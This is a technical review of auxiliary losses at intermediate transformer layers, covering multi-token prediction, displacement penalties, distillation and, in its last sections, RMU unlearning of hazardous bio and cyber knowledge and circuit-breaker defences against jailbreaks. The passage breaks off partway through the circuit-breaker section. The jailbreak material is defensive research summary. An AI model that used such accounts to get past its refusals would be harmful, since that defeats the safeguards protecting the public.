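In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) passed the output of a shared stack to n heads, each with one transformer layer and all using the same unembedding. They removed one layer from the shared stack for every extra head to keep the number of parameters equal. After training, the extra heads can be discarded or used to draft tokens. Drafting with them made generation up to three times as fast.

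*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) likewise adds its heads to the model's main stack. The heads thus usually attach at or near the top layer, and the extra losses train almost every layer. DeepSeek-V3, a large model from late 2024, also used multi-token prediction and shared one unembedding across all the predicted tokens.

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 300 million to 13 billion parameters and found that multi-token prediction made the small ones worse at programming problems and the large ones better. The largest solved 17% more problems on one benchmark and 12% more on another than with ordinary training. Predicting further ahead was not always better. On the first benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 30.0% of the problems at the first attempt with ordinary training, 33.8% when trained to predict four tokens, and 30.7% when trained to predict eight.

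Results on ordinary text were mixed. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the next two tokens instead of one did not change its average score on six standard benchmarks, and training it to predict four lowered the average slightly. Both models wrote better summaries than the one-token model. On GSM8K, the two-token model scored higher than the one-token model after 200 billion training tokens but lower after 500 billion.

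Small models can still benefit on particular skills. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models on children's stories and tested whether they could complete an invented two-token name that had appeared earlier. The smallest models learned this much better with two-token prediction, but the advantage disappeared at about 100 million parameters. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) also reports that the method has limited benefit for smaller models. It lists newer alternatives that predict the order of future tokens or a compressed summary of them.

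### Predicting the second token from early blocks

Moon and colleagues tried two-token prediction at the block boundaries, much lower in the network than usual. They added a branch for the second token to the transformer head, either at the first block only or at every auxiliary head. The final block always predicted only the next token.

At the first block alone, the two losses had equal weight. At every head, the main version shifted the weight with depth. With CE_1 for the next-token loss and CE_2 for the second-token loss, the loss at block i was

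L_i = (i/K) · CE_1 + (1 − i/K) · CE_2

With four blocks, the second token had a weight of 0.75 at the first block, 0.5 at the second and 0.25 at the third. The table gives the resulting gaps to ordinary training for K = 4.

| Where the second-token loss is attached | 125 million | 400 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | +0.078 | +0.075 |
| First block only | +0.074 | +0.062 |
| Every auxiliary head, weight falling with depth | +0.082 | +0.086 |
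| Every auxiliary head, equal weights | +0.085 | not run |

Two blocks have only one boundary between them. Predicting the second token at that boundary cut the gap from 0.028 to 0.017 in the smaller model and from 0.032 to 0.027 in the larger one.

Moon and colleagues suggest that an early second-token loss preserves information about the future that the many remaining layers can use. Near the output, they argue, the second token is a less certain target that competes with the next one, and too few layers remain to make up for the lost precision. In the version with falling weights, the next-token loss at the heads dropped from 3.09 after the first block to 2.86 after the third, while the second-token loss hardly changed, from 4.59 to 4.52. This fits their explanation, although later heads also have more layers beneath them.

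The evidence for placement is more limited than it may appear from the table, because each configuration had only one run. The researchers estimate random variation at about 0.0025 nats, based on a single pair of runs with identical settings. The first-block gain is about five times that estimate at 400 million parameters, but only about 1.6 times (0.004 nats) at 125 million.

The 400-million-parameter comparison between 0.062 and 0.086 also changes two things at once, the placement of the second-token loss and its weight on the first block, which is 0.5 in one run and 0.75 in the other. The equal-weights run at 125 million parameters changes only the placement, and its gap was 0.085 instead of 0.074. No run attached the second-token loss to the second or third block alone, so we can't tell which placement caused the harm.

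With four blocks at 400 million parameters, the heads also increased compute over ordinary training, by 39% when they predicted only the next token, 48% when the first block's head predicted two tokens, and 66% when every head did. The extra compute might explain some of the first-block gain, but not why the version that used the most compute did worst. Ordinary training could have used the same compute to train on more text, so all the gaps with ordinary training would probably be larger at equal compute.

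A future target must also be impossible to identify without predicting the text. Moon and colleagues tested a contrastive loss, which rewards a head for picking out the block's own future hidden state from a set of alternatives. The block learned to encode little besides position, which was enough to identify the right state, and the final next-token loss stalled at about 7.25. They then took the alternatives from the same position in other texts and added a next-token loss, but the block could still identify the right state by combining position with rough clues to the document. The gap with two blocks was 0.154, versus 0.028 with the next-token loss alone.

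### Whether ordinary models prepare for later tokens

In ordinary training, a hidden state gets a signal from later tokens without any auxiliary loss, because attention at later positions reads it. Let ℓ_j be the loss at position j, and θ_i the weights as used at position i. The total gradient is

Σ_i ∂ℓ_i/∂θ_i + Σ_i Σ_(j>i) ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i

The first sum improves each position's own prediction, and the second makes its state more useful for later predictions. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways a state could become useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes features for use at later positions even though they are irrelevant to the next token. In the breadcrumbs account, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later.

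They tested this with myopic training, which removes the second sum. Later positions can still read earlier hidden states, but a stop-gradient prevents their losses from shaping those states. Myopic training therefore blocks gradients between positions, whereas greedy local learning blocks them between layers.

On an artificial task where each position had to store a calculation for later ones, ordinary training nearly eliminated the error, while myopic training did only slightly better than always answering zero. On real text, the difference was much smaller. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not read earlier positions reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which supports the breadcrumbs account at this size.

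Wu and colleagues also trained a model to predict only the next token, using past states from the frozen ordinary model. It reached a loss of 3.26, so preparing for later tokens seems to worsen the current prediction very little. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size. These runs started from pretrained models, so the gap may partly reflect the difficulty of retraining a model that already prepares for later tokens.

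Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 for ordinary training and 3.29 for myopic training. The larger gap may be partly due to the method. Wu and colleagues stopped the gradient before the matrices that prepare past states for attention, so later losses still trained those matrices. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping it after the matrices, which also makes it harder for the model to learn how to read the past.

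One of their artificial tasks shows why preparing for later tokens can matter. It requires a circuit like an induction head, in which an early layer marks each position with the preceding token. The mark doesn't help predict the next token at that position, and myopic models failed to learn the task. A next-token loss at that early layer would likewise not directly train the model to write the mark.

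Information about future tokens can also be decodable without any preparation for them. In Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues found that features that mainly affected the next prediction contributed more to linear decoders of tokens further ahead than features that mainly affected later predictions did. This favours the breadcrumbs account of why future tokens are decodable, but preparation could still matter, since a state can help a later prediction without encoding the later token.

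Larger models do show some planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Models that planned had features for an upcoming word such as "accountant", and these features caused them to write "an" instead of "a". The ability grew with model size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task, including in models trained only to predict the next token.

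If the model uses one hidden state for both the next prediction and later ones, the two uses might compete. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) separates them by inserting an extra token after every word token. The model predicts at the extra token, and distant later positions can use only the states at the word tokens. This lowered the loss by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion.

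Much of that gain came from the additional computation. A control model had the same extra tokens but used them for both jobs, and it gained 0.048 nats at 1.7 billion parameters. Separating the jobs accounted for about 0.02 nats of the gain at every size. Most of these results come from single runs, but Monea and colleagues confirmed the advantage over the control with three seeds at 131 million parameters.

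Next-token losses on early layers don't necessarily reduce the information those layers carry about later tokens. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 1B with a version fine-tuned using LayerSkip. Linear decoders trained on the LayerSkip model's intermediate states predicted the next token up to 22 percentage points more accurately than those trained on the original model's. They also predicted the second and third tokens ahead more accurately, except on one programming benchmark, where the third-token scores were nearly equal.

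Unlike Moon and colleagues' blocks, LayerSkip's early layers receive gradients from the layers above. This model had also finished ordinary pretraining before the early losses began. Both differences could protect information that later layers need. The decoders also measure only the information they can read from a state, and according to the breadcrumbs account, a state that predicts the next token better should also contain more readable information about the tokens after it.

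## Regularisers that control where in the network the prediction forms

Moon and colleagues gave early blocks different tokens to predict. A regulariser can instead constrain the hidden states directly. Two 2026 projects use regularisers to control how much of the prediction forms in the late layers, but they are based on opposite views of whether forming it there is a fault.

### The jump at the last layer

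Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measured how far each layer turns the hidden state. They call this the layer's displacement:

Ψ_k = 1 − ½ (1 + cos(h_(k−1), h_k))

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the layer's input and output. Displacement is 0 if the layer leaves the state's direction unchanged and 1 if it reverses it. A cosine of 0.85 (an angle of about 32°) gives a displacement of 1 − ½ × 1.85 = 0.075. Displacement is half the Block Influence that *ShortGPT* uses to choose which layers to prune.

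Most middle layers have a displacement below 0.1, but the last layer's is usually much larger than its neighbours'. The jump rate measures this rise:

ζ_L = 100 · max(0, Ψ_L − Ψ_(L−1))

If displacement goes from 0.02 at the second-to-last layer to 0.12 at the last, the jump rate is 10.

Shibata and colleagues measured eight open models from the Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 100 LAMBADA passages. Seven had jump rates between 4.6 and 22.2. In the eighth, Gemma-7B, the jump came one layer earlier. The seven included a LayerSkip version of Llama, so training intermediate layers to predict the next token did not remove the jump.

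The jump also grew during training. The table shows the jump rate after different shares of the training steps.

| Model | 20% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1.03 | 5.37 | 11.2 |
| Pythia 12B | 1.10 | 4.55 | 10.0 |
| OLMo 1B | 6.06 | 8.84 | 11.9 |
| OLMo 7B | 4.94 | 7.63 | 10.3 |

The jump rate may depend on the number of weight updates as well as the amount of text. Two 170-million-parameter models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, but with different batch sizes, ended with different jump rates. The rate was 1.93 for the model with 20,000 updates and 7.24 for the one with 200,000.

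Shibata and colleagues suspect that the middle layers contribute too little, so the last layer has to compensate. But the last layer's position alone could explain the jump. No other layer uses its output, so it can turn the state sharply towards the form the unembedding needs without disrupting later computation.

### Penalising displacement

To test their hypothesis, the researchers added a weighted sum of displacements to the next-token loss:

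L_total = L_next-token + λ · Σ_k w_k Ψ_k

w_k = exp(αk) / Σ_j exp(αj)

λ is 1 in the main experiments. The weights w_k come from a softmax over the layer numbers, so they add up to 1. Each layer's weight is exp(α) times that of the layer below. For a 12-layer model, the weights are as follows.

| α | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Other nine layers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.75 |
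| 1 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 | less than 0.001 |

With α = 1, the last three layers get 95% of the weight at every depth tested. Three layers are a quarter of a 12-layer model but a tenth of a 30-layer one, so the same α concentrates the weight in a smaller fraction of a deeper model. Shibata and colleagues therefore warn that the best setting changes with the number of layers.

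When the researchers penalised only the last layer, its displacement fell, but the jump moved to the layer before it. Ψ_L depends on both h_(L−1) and h_L, so by the chain rule its gradient reaches every layer. The second-to-last layer can therefore learn to make the large turn, leaving only a small one for the last layer.

Spreading the penalty over several layers worked better. With α = 1, the jump rate fell to zero in models with 170 million, 1 billion and 3.4 billion parameters. In the largest, which has 30 layers, the last layer's displacement fell from 0.076 to 0.002 (from a turn of about 32° to one of 5°). Training took about as long as before, but memory use rose by 9% in the smallest model and 36% in the largest, because the penalty needs the hidden states from every layer.

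### How much the scores improved

Shibata and colleagues trained all three sizes on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They tested the models on LAMBADA and eight multiple-choice tasks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Parameters | Layers | Ordinary training | Displacement penalty, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 12 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
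| 3.4 billion | 30 | 60.2 | 60.8 |

Each row compares one pair of runs. Repeating the comparison at 170 million parameters with ten random seeds gave an average gain of 0.41 points instead of 1.0 (one-sided p = 0.034). Ordinary training did better with three of the ten seeds.

More than half of that 0.41 came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The penalty raised BoolQ scores by 2.1 points on average, which adds 0.24 to the nine-task average. But these scores varied between seeds from 51% to 62%, and guessing gives 50%. The three seeds where ordinary training did better were also the three where the penalty lowered the BoolQ score. The improvement on two sets of science questions was steadier, at about one point each. On LAMBADA, the only one of the nine tasks that tests next-token prediction directly, the average went from 32.2% to 32.0%. For a model of this size, the penalty seems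 to have helped with some questions without improving its next-token prediction.

The researchers also fine-tuned the 3.4-billion-parameter models to follow instructions and had GPT-4 grade their answers on three benchmarks. The average grade rose from 4.28 to 4.67, and the gain was similar with four other seeds. But the seeds changed only the fine-tuning, and all five comparisons started from the same two pretrained models, so a chance difference between those models would have appeared every time.

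### Whether the late weighting matters

At 170 million parameters, Shibata and colleagues also varied α. Equal weights on all layers (α = 0) gave an average score of 48.3, compared with 47.5 for ordinary training and 48.5 for the best late-weighted settings. Concentrating the penalty on late layers therefore added only 0.2 points to the 0.8-point gain from equal weighting. Intermediate settings scored 48.0 to 48.2. These differences are too small to rank the settings, since ordinary training runs with different seeds ranged from 47.3 to 48.5.

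The two weightings had very different effects on the hidden states. The table shows displacements for six of the twelve layers.

| Layer | Ordinary training | Equal weights, α = 0 | Late weights, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.256 | 0.030 | 0.264 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.055 |
| 6 | 0.063 | 0.017 | 0.076 |
| 9 | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.040 |
| 11 | 0.060 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| 12 | 0.132 | 0.037 | 0.007 |

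With equal weights, every layer turned the state less than in ordinary training, even though the method was supposed to increase turning in the middle layers. The score still rose. If that gain is real, more turning in the middle layers can't have caused it in that run.

Even with α = 1, displacement in the middle layers of the smallest model didn't rise to make up for the drop in the last layers. The total displacement of its last four layers fell from 0.31 to 0.09, while that of its first eight stayed at about 0.74. The 1-billion-parameter model fits the hypothesis better. The total for its last five layers fell from 0.25 to 0.10 and the total for its first eleven rose from 0.81 to 0.88, although almost half of that rise was in layer 1. In the 3.4-billion-parameter model, displacement rose in many of the earlier layers, but often only slightly, for example from 0.036 to 0.040 at layer 14.

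Results on a second training corpus give more support to late weighting. Equal weights scored 46.2, slightly below ordinary training (46.4), while α = 1 scored 47.0 and α = 0.3 scored 47.4. These are again single runs, but Shibata and colleagues repeated the comparison between α = 1 and ordinary training with five seeds, and α = 1 scored higher with every seed. The average gain, calculated from the individual scores, is 0.52 points. (The paper's text gives 0.41, the same figure as for the first corpus, but its p-value of 0.0052 matches 0.52.) BoolQ accounts for almost three quarters of the 0.52-point gain.

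The researchers also decoded each layer with the model's own unembedding and found that the penalty lowered the next-token loss at every intermediate layer, which they take as a sign that the middle layers do more useful work. For the layers just before the output, however, the penalty nearly guarantees this improvement. The final normalisation removes differences in length, so if the last layer rotates the state by only 5°, the state before it must already decode to something close to the final prediction.

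### Training for two phases

Oskin approached the same part of the network from the other side. In his ordinary 12-layer models, the prediction mostly appeared in the last few layers, and he tried to reproduce this division by means of a regulariser. He reused his all-layer angle penalty but gave each half of the stack its own target:

L_angle = (α/L) · Σ_k (cos φ_k − cos θ_k)²

As before, φ_k is the angle between layer k's logits and the final logits. The target θ_k is 90° for the first six layers (0–5) and 0° for the last six (6–11). The loss therefore pushes the first six layers' logits to be orthogonal to the final logits and the last six layers' logits to point in the same direction as the final logits.

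Six of eight training runs diverged, even though the first target seems easy to meet, since the logits in the middle of an ordinary model are already about 75° from the final ones. One of the six had trained stably at a perplexity of about 33 for 80% of the schedule before diverging.

Only two of the eight runs finished. One had a perplexity of 20.6 and a LAMBADA accuracy of 23.7%, somewhat worse than any of the five successful ordinary runs. The other had a perplexity of 33.0 and an accuracy of 16.1%. Oskin had excluded an ordinary run with a perplexity of 21.6 as unusable, so by that standard only one of the eight succeeded.

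Both completed runs met the angle targets. Their hidden states stayed about 90° from the read-out through the first half of the network, then turned by about 73° in a single layer. But in the worse run, the hidden states in layers 1–3 grew to as much as 114 times their length in ordinary models, and their participation ratio was only about 2 in layers 0–3. Oskin concludes that the easiest way for a model to avoid the read-out is to use very few directions, which leaves little room for computation. This is plausible, but the only evidence is one good run and one bad one. The loss also required the second half of the network to match the final prediction from layer 6 onward, about three layers before ordinary models reach it, and no run tested the two halves of the loss separately.

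### Adding a fixed rotation

Oskin then kept the loss and inserted a rotation R between the two halves:

h ← R h

The rotation is the same for every input, and training doesn't change it. It turns every hidden state by 90° without changing its length. He tried a dense rotation, which mixes all 768 entries of the state, and a sparse one, which turns each neighbouring pair of entries (a, b) into (−b, a).

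| Training | Usable runs | LAMBADA | Perplexity | Participation ratio, first seven layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 26.6% | 19.2 | 24 |
| Two-phase loss | 2 of 8 | 16.1% and 23.7% | 33.0 and 20.6 | 4–22 |
| Loss and dense rotation | 7 of 8 | 25.7% | 19.3 | 54 |
| Loss and sparse rotation | 9 of 9 | 26.0% | 19.2 | 30 |

Adding the rotation made training far more reliable than the loss alone did, and quality matched that of ordinary training. The choice of rotation made little difference. In 25 runs with 13 different rotations, LAMBADA accuracy ranged from 22.6% to 28.7% and averaged 26.3%.

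The comparison with ordinary training is less certain. If the sparse rotation had no effect on reliability, a split as uneven as nine of nine against five of nine would still arise about 8% of the time. The models with a rotation also trained with the two-phase loss, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Nobody had tuned the ordinary runs for stability, so a better recipe might have made them as reliable without a rotation.

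Oskin's explanation is that the loss alone makes the model search for a set of directions away from the read-out while holding its states there, and that the rotation supplies those directions in advance. A little algebra suggests another possibility. Write h̃_k = R h_k for the states before the rotation. If we ignore the learned gains in the normalisation and the subtraction of the mean, we can rotate the weights of the first half to match and obtain a network that computes the same function with no rotation in the middle. In this version, the loss decodes the first half as

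W_U · Norm(h_k) = W_U Rᵀ · Norm(h̃_k)

The loss now keeps the first half away from the directions in W_U Rᵀ, but the model produces its output with W_U. The early layers can therefore start writing the answer in the form that W_U will read after the rotation, and the loss won't detect it. Training may have become reliable because the rotation removed most of the constraint.

Oskin checked whether the rotation only reorients a prediction that is already complete. Across the boundary, a best-fit rotation accounts for about 0.38 of the change in the hidden state, as it does late in ordinary models, so the layers after the boundary still add a great deal. This doesn't show whether the earlier layers had already begun forming the prediction. Decoding R h_k instead of h_k in layers 0–5 would test that. If the final token were readable there, the two-phase loss would have hidden the early prediction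 from the logit lens without delaying it.

The rotation has a second effect in these models because they use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Without the rotation, the state starts out pointing along the read-out direction of the current token, which is rarely also the next token, and the layers have to correct for this. The rotation turns the current token's embedding away from its own read-out direction. Testing the rotation in a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices would show whether this effect contributes to the benefit.

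### The same loss in another architecture

In the September 2026 follow-up, *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin used the two-phase loss without a rotation in a different kind of 12-layer transformer. Each feed-forward unit computes two numbers between 0 and 1, A and B. It writes one learned vector multiplied by A · B and another multiplied by A · (1 − B), so A sets how much the unit writes and B sets the mix of the two vectors. The attention heads apply the same operations to the vectors they average.

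All eight runs succeeded. Their perplexities (19.23 to 19.43) and LAMBADA accuracies (23.4% to 27.4%) were about the same as those of successful ordinary models. In earlier work on this architecture, training had diverged when more than about half of each layer used the new units. Oskin credits the two-phase loss with removing that limit.

The evidence for this is indirect, because Oskin trained no matching models without the loss. The new models also had a learned scale for each layer's output and two small penalties on A and B, which push them towards 0 or 1 and away from staying constant. Any of these could have helped. The result does show that the two-phase loss isn't inherently unstable, since the targets that broke six of eight runs in one architecture caused no failures in another. Oskin leaves open why the outcomes differ. Bounded units may make it harder for hidden states to grow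 as they did in the bad run, which would fit his earlier diagnosis.

### Whether late change is wasteful

Shibata and colleagues treat the jump at the last layer as a sign that the middle layers are underused. Oskin thinks writing the prediction late serves a purpose, because attention would blur any predictions written earlier.

The two measures can give different results for the same layer, because displacement is calculated without the unembedding, while Oskin measures his angles from the final logits. The rotation he inserts turns every state by 90°, a displacement of 0.5, but adds no information about the next token.

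A very small displacement can also decide the prediction. Suppose the read-out directions of tokens A and B differ by a vector of length 1, and a state of length 10 is at right angles to that vector, so the tokens are tied. The last layer then adds a vector of length 2 along the difference, in the direction that favours A. This turns the state by 11°, a displacement of 0.01. In a model with 768-dimensional states, RMSNorm without gains scales the result to a length of about 27.7, which puts A ahead by 27.7 × 2/10.2, or about 5.4 logits, with a probability above 99%. Removing the jump therefore doesn't prove that the last layer has stopped deciding the prediction.

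The two sets of results are also easier to reconcile than the two interpretations. Oskin's earlier penalties pulled all twelve layers towards the final prediction and either lowered quality or produced large opposing writes. With α = 1, the penalty of Shibata and colleagues has little effect on the first two thirds of a 12-layer model, so attention there can still mix information away from the read-out. Late writing could be useful even if it doesn't all have to happen in the last layer.

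An experiment could separate the two views by splitting each late write into the part that raises the logit of the final top token and the part at right angles to it. One group of models would train with a penalty on the first part, another with a penalty on the second, and a third with neither, with λ adjusted so that both penalties reduce late displacement by the same amount.

If Oskin is right, the first penalty should raise the next-token loss or make attention write against the answer, as it did under his all-layer angle penalty, while the second should do less harm. If late layers are doing work that the middle layers could do better, the first penalty should lower the next-token loss, and deleting a middle layer should then hurt the model more than it would hurt an ordinary model. Equal gains from both penalties would suggest that limiting movement helps as a general regulariser, and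 the result with equal weights is already some evidence for this. Each group would need several seeds, because ordinary 170-million-parameter runs differed from one another by more than the average gain. Shibata and colleagues trained a model of that size in 16 hours on four H100 GPUs, so many laboratories could afford the experiment.

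## Losses that pull hidden states towards a target

Shibata and colleagues penalised how far a layer turns the hidden state, whatever direction it ended up in. Other auxiliary losses specify where the state should go:

L_aux = D(h_k, target)

D measures how far the hidden state is from its target, usually by squared distance or by the angle between the two vectors. The target can be a fixed vector, another model's hidden state on the same text, or the same model's hidden state on a different text. Engineers use these losses to compress large models and to change the behaviour of models that are already trained.

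### What the attachment layer decides

A loss computed on the hidden state at layer k can train layers 1 to k, but engineers often freeze some of them. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), for example, sets the layer where the loss is computed separately from the layers it trains.

The remaining L − k layers receive the altered state. If a loss on the output also trains the model, those layers can learn to use the change or cancel it. If the target loss is the only one, they get no gradient, so their weights don't change. Their inputs then differ from those they were trained on, and they can compensate only through self-repair.

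The choice of k also affects the strength of the loss, because hidden states get longer with depth. If states at layer 28 are five times as long as at layer 7, the same relative error gives a squared distance 25 times as large. A fixed target vector, by contrast, gets shorter relative to the state with depth, so it may be much longer than the state at layer 7 but short compared with the state at layer 28. Comparisons between layers therefore have to adjust for length or use cosine similarity, which ignores it.

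### Copying a larger model's hidden states

Knowledge distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The main loss is usually the KL divergence between their output distributions. Many methods also pull the student's hidden states towards the teacher's:

L = KL(p_T ‖ p_S) + λ · Σ_i D(A_i h^S_(s_i), h^T_(t_i))

Layer s_i of the student copies layer t_i of the teacher, and A_i is a learned matrix that converts between their widths if these differ. A three-layer student can't copy all twelve layers of its teacher one for one, so someone has to choose which teacher layer each student layer copies. *ALP-KD* (2020) describes the usual choices as somewhat arbitrary and draws on all the teacher's layers instead.

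In *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, Yu, Wen and Mou (2025) tested how much the layer mapping matters. They compared the usual forward mapping, which takes evenly spaced teacher layers in order, with mappings that make little sense: the reverse order, random orders (averaged over five seeds), and one that pulled every student layer towards the teacher's middle layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent on MNLI, a task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The teacher, a 12-layer BERT, scored 84.5.

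| Mapping | 3 layers, random start | 3 layers, copied weights | 6 layers, copied weights | 9 layers, copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden-state loss | 63.2 | 77.4 | 82.1 | 84.2 |
| Forward | 72.5 | 79.7 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Reverse | 69.3 | 79.2 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| All to the middle layer | 74.0 | 79.4 | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| Random order | 71.2 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.4 |

In three-layer students, every mapping almost always helped, and reversing the order lowered the score by only half a point when the student started from copied teacher weights. Yu and colleagues conclude that the mapping doesn't matter much. The one exception to the benefit was a data-to-text task, where students with random starting weights got worse under every mapping, with BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference texts) falling from 38.8 to about 33.

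The conclusion fits the deeper students less well. With six layers, the forward mapping gained 1.4 points and the others gained 0.2 at most. The difference is small, but only the forward mapping made the hidden-state loss worth adding. With nine layers, no mapping clearly helped.

Yu and colleagues explain the similar results by arguing that either teacher layer would pull the student's hidden state in roughly the same direction. They measured the angle between the directions from that hidden state to two different teacher layers, and it was mostly less than 90°.

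This should hold best while the student is far from its targets. Suppose two teacher states lie at (10, 0) and (10, 4). From a student at (0, 0), the directions to them are 22° apart. From (9, 1), they are 117° apart, so the two targets pull in conflicting directions. A student that can get close to its teacher may therefore be more sensitive to the mapping. This could explain why the order mattered more with six layers than with three, but the nine-layer results don't show the same pattern.

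Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues (2023), in *How to Distill your BERT*, found much larger differences between teacher layers. They distilled a 12-layer RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, into three-layer students. Each student started with the weights of three teacher layers, and any hidden-state loss pulled it towards those same layers. The scores are averages over seven language tasks, with four runs each.

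| Teacher layers | Output loss only | With hidden-state loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 12 | 71.8 | 75.8 |
| 1, 8, 12 | 76.2 | 77.6 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 79.4 | 78.8 |

The lowest layers did best, but mostly because their copied weights gave the student a better start. Without a hidden-state loss, switching from layers 4, 8 and 12 to layers 1, 2 and 3 gained 7.6 points. With the loss, the same switch gained only 3.0. The loss raised scores by 4.0 points for the students with the worst starting weights and lowered them by 0.6 for those with the best. Yu and colleagues likewise found that the loss helped most when the student started from random weights.

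Neither study isolates the effect of the attachment layer. Yu and colleagues changed the target while keeping a loss on every student layer, and Wang and colleagues changed the target and the starting weights together. *DistillLens* (2026) comes closer by varying which five intermediate layers carry losses. Each loss compares student and teacher hidden states decoded with the logit lens. Attaching the losses to the first five layers, or to the last five before the output, improved substantially on a baseline without them, but spreading them through the stack worked best.

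The layer mapping may matter more when the student copies something other than hidden states. *CompoDistill* (2025) matches attention in models that process images as well as text. In its experiments, mapping groups of student layers to groups of teacher layers worked better than sampling the teacher's layers evenly or pairing each student layer with the most similar teacher layer.

### Unlearning with a random target

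Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pulls hidden states towards a deliberately useless target, unlike distillation, which gives the student a useful state to copy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced RMU to remove knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. WMDP uses four-option questions as a proxy measure of such knowledge, so guessing gives a score of 25%.

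RMU computes one loss on hazardous text x_f and another on ordinary text x_r:

L = ‖h_k(x_f) − c · u‖² + α · ‖h_k(x_r) − h_k^orig(x_r)‖²

Here u is a random unit vector, c sets the length of the target, and h_k^orig is the hidden state in the original model. The first term, the forget loss, pushes the hidden state of hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector at every token. If it reached zero, the layers above k could not distinguish one hazardous text from another. The second term, the retain loss, keeps the hidden states of ordinary text close to their values in the original model.

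The first version of the method, called CUT, pushed hidden states in a meaningful direction. The researchers computed this direction by subtracting the model's state for a prompt such as "You are an expert at bioterrorism" from its state for the same prompt with "a novice" in place of "an expert". Further tests showed that the benefit came from making the hidden states longer, not from their direction, so the researchers switched to random vectors.

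Lengthening the hidden state can do harm even if the original content survives, because normalisation then shrinks that content, as happens with entropy neurons. If training adds a vector at right angles to the content and ten times as long, the next layer receives the content at about a tenth of its usual size. The final normalisation likewise shrinks what the later layers write.

The researchers tried the loss at layers ranging from the third to the last and chose early ones. They used layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, which have 32 layers, and layer 15 for the 60-layer Yi-34B. In each model, they trained only the feed-forward weights of that layer and the two before it, because they think these weights encode knowledge. In Zephyr, the 25 layers above the loss therefore kept their original weights.

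CUT lowered Zephyr's accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP's biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on its cybersecurity questions. Zephyr's MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Yi-34B's MMLU accuracy fell more, from 72.9% to 69.0%. According to the researchers, RMU performs as well as CUT.

RMU sharply lowered accuracy on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the removed knowledge, but the overall MMLU score doesn't show where the losses occurred. In a separate test, the researchers used RMU to remove Zephyr's knowledge of international and professional law. Accuracy on those subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, but accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%. The retain loss did not prevent this, perhaps because jurisprudence shares much of its vocabulary with the other legal subjects.

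### Whether unlearning needs an early layer

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, also found that RMU works less well at middle and later layers. They then proposed a variant, Adaptive RMU, that is effective at most layers. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, the variant changes only the length of the target, from a constant c to

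β · ‖h_k^orig(x_f)‖

The target's length thus grows with that of the hidden state it replaces. If this change is enough to make later layers work, much of the early layers' advantage came from a target that was too short for later ones. Steering vectors of fixed length can also be too short for later layers.

RMU is also sensitive to its other settings. When *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) searched for settings for Llama-3 8B, most combinations either left the model unaffected or seriously harmed it. The search included layers 3 and 17, and the paper selected layer 3, which is less than a tenth of the way up. The RMU runs in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) instead all compute the loss at layer 7 and train layers 5 to 7, even when they remove different kinds of knowledge.

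RMU no longer has the best reported results. The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) lowers the accuracy of Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions more than RMU does, and leaves them with slightly higher MMLU scores.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended RMU's approach to defend against jailbreaks, prompts that get a chat model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They argue that ordinary safety training teaches a model to begin a refusal but leaves it able to produce the harmful answer, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still obtain that answer. They therefore trained on the hidden states behind harmful answers, which they expect to be similar whichever attack is used.

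Their main method, representation rerouting, also combines two losses. With x_s for harmful text, they are

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h^orig(x_s), h(x_s)))

L_retain = ‖h^orig(x_r) − h(x_r)‖

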